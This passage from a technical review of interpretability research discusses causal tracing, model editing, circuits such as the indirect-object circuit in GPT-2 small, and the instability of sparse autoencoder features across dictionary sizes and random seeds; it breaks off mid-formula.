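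The peak also depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. With a window of five layers, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the swap produced hardly any. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They prefer the swap because noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training, though they don't claim that the results with noise are illusory.

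### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts in a single MLP layer, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the MLP's second weight matrix, $W$, as a memory that receives a key vector and returns a value vector. The key $k_*$ represents the subject, averaged over several short texts that end with its name. An optimisation finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME then changes the matrix to

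$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and $C$ keeps the change to other stored values small. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for virtually all the test facts, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. Averaged over facts, the edits generalised best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

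Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default layer for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

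ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failure at the last layer. But they found much the same when they scored the edits on paraphrases, used other editing methods, or tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance.

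They also tested whether a mismatch in units explained the result. The result was the same when they edited five layers to match a tracing window of five, when they used a tracing window of ten, and when they looked only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Averaging across facts did make a difference. On average, both tracing and editing favour the early to middle layers, but tracing effects for individual facts often peak elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and ROME can still change those facts at layer 6.

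The original hypothesis can partly explain this. If any middle layer can store a fact, edits should succeed at many layers, whichever one the model used in training. But then a successful edit doesn't reveal where the fact was originally stored. Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. The two papers cite the same study of BERT for opposite points, one that layers can change places with little harm and the other that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Lad and colleagues found that models mostly tolerated swaps of adjacent layers, which supports only a limited kind of interchangeability.

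Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing in a narrower role. It shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact, which need not be the best place to intervene. It also drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one case they describe, the best edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the full model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

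### Can a few neurons hold a fact?

Dai and colleagues had proposed a much smaller unit. They attributed each fact to between two and five "knowledge neurons" in the MLPs, which they found with gradient-based attribution scores. When they set these neurons to zero, the right answer became less probable and other answers changed little.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, one neuron stood out for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural "these" and "those". The search identified the plural neuron for every noun paired with a plural word. These neurons were as localised as the ones for facts and lay in the same top layers. This is further evidence against the idea that BERT handles grammar in lower layers than meaning.

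Part of this localisation comes from the procedure, which adjusts a threshold until between two and five neurons remain. It therefore returns a handful whether or not the model's computation depends on so few. Switching off the plural neuron did make plural words less probable, but it also made "scattered" less probable, a word that often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require one. Switching off the neurons changed which form was more probable in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset.

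Niu and colleagues also criticise ROME. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but the change did not carry over to prompts that began with "Rome". They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, not knowledge. Whether that follows depends partly on what counts as "knowledge". Meng and colleagues had already reported that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately. This limits what an edit achieves, but the MLPs could still store one direction. However, Niu and colleagues reject the pessimistic reading of Hase's results. They expect a better understanding of mechanisms to improve editing once researchers look beyond the MLPs.

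More recent evidence for single neurons concerns entities, not individual facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven models for neurons that respond consistently to one person or thing across different prompts, and found them mainly in early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one such neuron removed the model's recall about its entity but not about others. For most entities, activating a single neuron was enough to recover correct knowledge even when the prompt didn't mention the entity. These effects are much stronger than those Niu and colleagues found, but the neuron could be identifying the entity for later layers, with the facts stored elsewhere. The causal results also varied between model families.

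### Sets of layers in newer models

A window assumes that its layers are adjacent. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, dropped that assumption and searched for sets of layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each model. They first found the earliest layer after which the subject's vectors needed no further processing. Then they passed those vectors through as few of the preceding layers as possible, using activations from a prompt about someone else for the skipped layers, such as Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel.

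On average, Llama had finished processing the subject by about layer 5 and Qwen by about layer 8, and most facts needed a set of several layers. These sets skipped at least one layer for 78.6% of facts in Qwen but only 33.1% in Llama, so a block of neighbouring layers describes most facts in Llama fairly well. For about 80% of facts in both models, a second search found a different set of layers that also produced the right answer. These alternative sets were longer and ended much deeper in the network.

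Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may never use the alternatives in a normal run. The locations of the alternatives also depend on the method. When the skipped layers no longer received activations from another subject, the alternative sets in Llama were about as long as before, but on average they ended at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9. The number of layers a fact needs therefore seems more robust than their position. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this could explain the results on editing, because an edit can succeed at any step the computation must pass through, even if the information comes from somewhere else.

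*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how grouping layers into windows can both reveal structure and create it. The model, LLaDA-8B, writes by filling in masked tokens over several steps. A ten-layer window produced one peak at layers 0 to 8 and another at layers 18 to 25, but the paper identifies the second as an artefact of the windowing. Ablating any single MLP layer had an effect of no more than about 0.03, while restoring MLPs 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.78. Ablation and restoration figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Also restoring the attention output of layer 0 raised the joint effect to 0.94, about the same as restoring the whole network.

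Studies of several other models have also found the early MLP site. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found it with windows in all four models tested, and disabling MLPs pointed to the same region. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) found the same localisation, but weaker, when a model received speech. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that in Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLPs. Meng and colleagues had already seen signs that early attention plays a larger part in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2, so some disagreements about location come from differences between models, not from the choice of unit.

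The fact itself may also be too large a unit. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. Most of the tracing experiments asked models to complete a short sentence, so the layers they found may be where a model recalls a fact for that task rather than where it stores the fact for all tasks.

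## Circuits: one task explained with heads, edges, positions and features

Layers and windows of layers locate a computation only roughly. A circuit should also explain how the computation works, by naming the components involved and what each passes to the next. The best-known circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the indirect object, who receives the drink. Researchers have since studied the same behaviour in the same model with several other units.

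### The circuit of attention heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested it on sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. It averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

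They worked backwards from the output. For each sentence, they made a second version with three unrelated names, none repeated, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". They then ran the model on the original sentence, replacing one head's output with its value from the second version, but only along paths that reach the logits without passing through another head. Replacing the output of any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) greatly reduced the logit difference. They next looked for earlier heads that influenced those three, and repeated this step until they had 26 heads in seven groups.

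| Group | Token where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The one after the first "John" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Signal the same thing by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | The last token, "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
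| Name mover heads | The last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | The last token | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | The last token | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

The model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles separately. When they passed the vector for a name directly through a name mover's weights, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and that the position matters more.

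"Interpretability in the Wild" measured faithfulness by setting the output of every head outside the circuit to its average over the sentences with three names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is a plain ratio that doesn't subtract the score of a fully ablated model. The experiment also left all the MLPs running, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 87% doesn't come from the 26 heads alone.

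A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came even closer to the full model's logit difference, missing it by 0.1 instead of 0.46. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads that the smaller circuit omits compensated. They therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. Their larger circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but a targeted search found sets whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56.

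### Ablating edges instead of heads

An edge connects one component's output to one later component's input. A head's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can replace one term of that sum for that head alone. Ablating an edge changes the input of just one later component, whereas ablating a whole head changes the input of every later component.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways.

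| Change to the original test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Ablate with values from another sentence instead of an average | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads |
| Ablate at every token position, including those the circuit uses | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the average | Higher |
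| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, presumably because the ablation also cuts connections that work against that name. The test of edges at specific positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, so Miller and colleagues find its result concerning. They argue that the original researchers would have trusted their circuit less if they had seen that score, and might have chosen different edges.

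The last row of the table keeps the same unit but changes how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average of 3 by the full model's average of 2.25 gives 133%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 100% and 400%, which average to 250%. Sentences on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the second calculation, and some scored tens of thousands of percent. Even with the original ablation, scores varied widely between sentences, so 87% describes the average better than it describes any particular sentence.

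Even when a model's true circuit is known, whether an edge seems necessary can depend on how researchers test it. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each token, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. If researchers replace the edge's value with one from another input, nothing changes, so the edge seems unnecessary. If they set the value to zero, they remove the position information and the model fails.

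An earlier comparison ran three automated search methods with replacement ablation but judged them against a circuit found with zero ablation, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, none of the methods made any mistakes. The IOI circuit also depends on the type of ablation. Averaging over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit of 26 heads explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names but not why it predicts a name at all.

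### Separating token positions

The original IOI circuit specifies the tokens at which each head matters, but Wang and colleagues worked this out by hand. Automated searches usually add up an edge's effects over all positions and then keep or drop the edge everywhere. One common method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of an edge $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$g(e) = (z_u^{*} - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M$$

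where $z_u$ and $z_u^{*}$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the altered prompt, and the gradient $\nabla_v M$ measures how strongly the output measure $M$ responds to the input of $v$.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways adding up these estimates can mislead. An edge with an effect of +100 at one token and −95 at another totals 5 and looks unimportant. An edge with an effect of 10 at each of 15 tokens totals 150 and outranks an edge with an effect of 100 at a single token.

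They measured both problems for IOI in GPT-2 small. Letting positive and negative effects cancel across positions replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while running the same method on different subsets of the data replaced 3.9%. Ranking edges by their total effect instead of their largest effect at any one token replaced 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the corresponding control. Ignoring position therefore distorts the circuit, but more than four fifths of the highest-ranked edges stay the same in each comparison.

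Haklay and colleagues extended EAP to score each edge separately at each position, including the edges through which attention moves information between tokens. They counted how often a circuit gave the same top prediction as the full model. In GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, position-aware circuits matched the model with far fewer edges than conventional circuits. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a conventional circuit has to include an edge at every token even if the edge matters at only one.

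Token positions are hard to compare across sentences of different lengths, so Haklay and colleagues grouped tokens into spans that play the same role. For example, "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. For prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", people split the starting year into its first and last two digits, while a language model given only the text put all four digits in one span. Keeping the year whole made small circuits less faithful but large ones more faithful. For IOI, spans that people had designed with GPT-2 small in mind worked slightly less well in Llama 3 8B than automatically generated ones, so the best way to divide a sentence may depend on the model.

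### Replacing heads with features

A head can carry several pieces of information at once. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tried to separate them at each place in the IOI circuit. They first built a dictionary from three properties that Wang and colleagues had identified, namely the right name, the repeated name and the order of the two. The direction for a property $a$ having the value $v$ is the average activation over prompts where it does, minus the average over all prompts:

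$$u_{a=v} = \operatorname{mean}\{h(p) : a(p) = v\} - \bar{h}$$

Here $h(p)$ is the activation on prompt $p$ and $\bar{h}$ is the overall average. Three such directions, one per property, approximated each activation well. To change a property, the researchers subtracted one direction and added another. More than 80% of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt that had the new property.

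SAEs did worse. In SAEs trained on IOI sentences, editing up to six features could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name. SAEs trained on general web text often required editing 32 or more features, and gave no better control than IOI-trained SAEs whose directions were random and fixed during training. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs extensively, so better ones might narrow the gap.

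The SAE features were easier to interpret than to use for control. Those active on IOI sentences matched the role that Wang and colleagues had assigned to each head. This supports the original account, but not independently, because the researchers looked mainly for features that matched combinations of the same three properties.

Changing the unit of analysis can hide information, as it does in head 10.0, one of the name movers. The head's queries contain both names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs found features for many of the right names but for few of the repeated ones. The directions for the right names were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shortened them, more features for repeated names appeared. Someone who had only the original SAE features would probably conclude, wrongly, that the repeated name is missing from these queries.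 The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more features with no clear meaning. This could be an artefact of how SAEs learn, though Makelov and colleagues point out that the two-way distinction may not be the most compact description of the activations.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features as the nodes of a circuit. They studied subject-verb agreement rather than IOI. For instance, a model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They estimated the effect of every feature, kept those above a threshold and set the rest to their averages. They also included error nodes, which hold the part of an activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

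| Model | Features and error nodes that explain most of the behaviour | Neurons that explain half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 100 | About 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 500 | About 50,000 |

Crowdworkers rated the features in Pythia-70M as much easier to interpret than neurons, and these ratings don't depend on how nodes are counted. The counts in the table are somewhat biased in favor of features, because an error node is a whole vector and can hold far more information than a single neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early components respond to specific words that differed between the two sets of sentences.

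The circuits interpreted in detail were smaller still, with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, and each had a faithfulness of only 0.21. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the intervening clause ends, so that the information can reach the verb. This account is more specific than a list of heads, but it covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

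### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if different units and tests select different circuits, one of those circuits might be the correct one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this idea on networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried removing every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time.

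They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, about 536 readings fitted each circuit's activations. XOR, for example, can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the same circuit may fit more than one such formula. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithm's steps when they intervened on those neurons. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

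The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may allow fewer alternative readings than these toy networks. However, the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

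Méloux and colleagues accept that having several valid explanations may be fine if the aim is to predict or control a model, and supporters of subspace patching have used the same defence. This defence is less satisfactory when the aim is to identify which algorithm the model runs.

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated searches for IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the data 100 times, paraphrased prompts and changed the settings. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common would score 50/150, or 0.33. The circuits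 were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change. Some of the instability arises before any search, because the effect of each edge on IOI varied greatly from sentence to sentence even when the researchers computed it exactly.

The circuit a method finds can depend on details that should be irrelevant. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) examined ACDC, a method that starts at the output and tests edges one at a time. Changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer produced substantially different circuits. Changing the names in the IOI sentences had a similar effect on the circuits found with EAP.

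A better method can reduce the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, whose circuits overlapped across resampled data at least as much as those of a standard method and were about as faithful. The paper also found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so a circuit averaged over 15 templates could combine several mechanisms. Still, circuits can work beyond the sentences they came from. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits from one variant of a task on another variant, and lists seven of 136 pairs in which the transfer failed in both directions. Other pairs may have failed in one direction.

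### Attribution graphs and supernodes

In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, each of which describes a single prompt instead of averaging over many. Its researchers replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. The nodes of a graph are the features active at each token, the input tokens, the likely outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The researchers held the attention patterns fixed at their original values so that the direct effect of one node on another is linear.

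The full graph is far too large to read, so they pruned it. They took the absolute strengths of the edges entering each node and scaled them to add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of one node on another, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Removing the nodes and then the edges with the least influence on the output typically cut the number of nodes about tenfold.

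What remained was often still too complicated, so the researchers grouped features with similar meanings and roles by hand into "supernodes". For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one supernode contained features related to Texas and another contained features that promote the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the claim that the model represents the state as an intermediate step. It doesn't show that the supernode's boundaries are right, since a somewhat different group of features might have had the same effect.

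*Subsets and quotients in interpretability* distinguishes between explaining part of a network exactly and describing the whole network roughly. It gives the IOI circuit as a typical example of the first. Attribution graphs combine the two, because pruning selects part of the network and grouping then removes detail within that part. A short, readable graph therefore depends on a researcher's judgement as well as on the model.

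Holding attention patterns fixed would seriously limit a graph of IOI. The graph could show that information about "Mary" reaches the output through the name movers. But it would miss how the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

### Decomposing the parameters

SAEs and transcoders divide up a model's activations. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire instead divided up the weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder that training keeps small:

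$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training rewards a decomposition in which few subcomponents matter at a time and ablating the others hardly changes the model's output.

The test is stricter than the usual one for circuits. If two components have opposite effects that cancel out, removing just one changes the output but removing both does not, so a test that ablates everything outside the circuit at once could miss them. Braun and colleagues therefore require that researchers can ablate the unimportant subcomponents wholly or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. They can't try every combination, so they test random ones and search for those that do the most damage.

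Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and less prone to splitting one concept into many. The researchers also used the subcomponents to change how the model predicts emoticons. The most relevant result for IOI is that some attention computations were spread over several heads. If the same is true of GPT-2 small, a "name mover head" may be one piece of a larger mechanism, or may contain parts of several. The researchers didn't test this. Their subcomponents also depend on training choices, and they are unsure whether some of those choices are the best ones.

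### Which parts of the IOI story survive

The broad account holds up under every unit researchers have applied to IOI in GPT-2 small. Earlier heads detect the repeated name, later heads use its identity and position to direct attention away from it, and the name movers copy the other name. Testing edges changed the circuit's score but did not suggest a different algorithm. Separating positions is consistent with the original account, which already assigned the steps to different tokens. The features Makelov and colleagues found also fit, although their search started from the same three properties. By contrast, the exact list of heads and edges depends on the method, and the 87% figure applies to only one test.

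Some of the evidence doesn't depend on dividing up the network. If the model relies on detecting a repeat, repeating the right name should lead to more errors. Wang and colleagues put an extra sentence in the middle of the prompt, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The result also supports only the step that detects repeats.

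The account may also be specific to this model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of them did not attend to either name.

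## Learned features: dictionary size and random seed

Everyone who studies the attention heads in GPT-2 small studies the same 144 heads, but SAE features depend on the dictionary size and the random initial weights. Two researchers can therefore apply the same method to the same layer and get different features. A conclusion based on one dictionary may not fully hold for a larger dictionary or different initial weights.

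### One feature becomes several

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained dictionaries of several sizes on the 512 neurons of Anthropic's small language model. The dictionary with 512 features had one that was active on base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern called feature splitting.

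Each of the three base64 features tracked a meaningful distinction. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits, a distinction that helps the model predict the next token. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so a token that ends in a digit is usually followed by a character that isn't a digit. The third feature fired on strings that decode to ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not see at first. They had not been looking for this distinction, and they would not have found it with the smaller dictionary.

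Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. On this view, dictionary size sets the level of detail, and the exact number matters little. But in their own data, features merged as well as split. Among the features for mathematics and physics, a feature in a larger dictionary sometimes combined parts of several features from a smaller one.

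### Why nine features can beat six

The way researchers train SAEs explains merging. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three shapes in three colours. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square would activate two. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one.

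The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions $b$ and $s$ of length one, and that the activation for a blue square is $b + s$. Both dictionaries can rebuild this vector exactly, so only the penalty separates them:

$$\text{six features: } \lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda, \qquad \text{nine features: } b + s = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{b+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \text{ so the penalty is } \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

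The square root appears because every feature's direction must have length one. Limiting the number of active features in an SAE, instead of penalising their strengths, creates the same incentive, because a single active feature leaves more of the limit for others.

The combined features use three extra dictionary entries, but the training loss has no term for dictionary size. In a small dictionary, those entries would take space from other concepts. Representing ten colours and ten shapes takes 20 entries with separate features and 100 with combined ones. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations, so adding features does not necessarily bring an SAE closer to the simplest concepts.

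### Features with gaps in them

The sparsity penalty has a less obvious effect when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so an SAE can reduce the penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and leaving the general "starts with S" feature off for that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

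The example comes from an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. One feature looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word. Instead, a feature for variants of "short" activated. This feature had only about a fifth of the main feature's similarity to a probe's "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from this feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

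In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations from four known directions and trained an SAE with exactly four features on them. The SAE recovered all four directions when they occurred independently. But when the second direction occurred only together with the first, the feature for the first did not activate whenever the second was present. The SAE had enough features in both cases, so the failure came from the co-occurrence rather than a shortage of features.

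Absorption is more troublesome than splitting. In another SAE for the same model, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital letters and another for small ones. It is easy to see what these two features do and to combine them. An absorbed feature looks like a complete detector in its strongest examples, and the cases it misses are hard to guess. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They warn that it matters most when a feature is meant to catch every instance of bias or deception.

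Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps without choosing a concept in advance. They gave a language model passages that activate a feature, asked it to write similar ones, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages on which it was active. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages. Human raters judged 79% of the passages that features missed to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples, so poor passages did not explain the misses. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, across seven kinds of SAE and up to a million features. However, the study had to exclude features that were rare or needed a long context, which made up 51% of the features in dictionaries of 65,000 and 79% in dictionaries of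 a million.

### Are there canonical units?

Leask and colleagues turned these observations into a test of the "true features" conjecture. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method called SAE stitching. The experiments used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Each feature in the larger SAE was matched to the most similar one in the smaller SAE by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, features whose best match scored below 0.7 generally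 improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added to it, so they carried information it had missed. Adding features that scored above 0.7 tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice, so these features had to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

The researchers moved step by step from the SAE with 768 features to one with 12,288 by adding the first kind of feature and swapping the second, and the reconstruction improved on average at each stage. The smaller dictionaries were incomplete as well as less detailed. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE's reconstruction was noticeably worse wherever that phrase appeared.

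Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 feature directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from an average of four "meta-features", out of 2,304 in total. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-features resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. These results fit the colour and shape account, in which large dictionaries contain combinations of features that small ones list separately.

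The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the feature directions, leaving almost half unexplained. The researchers also tested the labels by giving a language model the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asking which of five feature descriptions they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random features, which the general topic would often be enough to rule out. A meta-SAE also has its own sparsity limit and dictionary size, so its meta-features are no more certain to be atomic than the features it divides.

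The stitching result is stronger because it depends on measured reconstruction rather than labels. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. They advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Changing only the random seed

A more direct test of uniqueness is to train the same SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the model, the data and the data order the same, and changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. They matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least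 0.7 in both cases.

By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each for Pythia 160M shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features each, shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher using a different seed would have missed that feature.

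Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features reappear and how much the others matter. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For every feature in one of them, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a feature of cosine similarity} \geq 0.7}{95}$$

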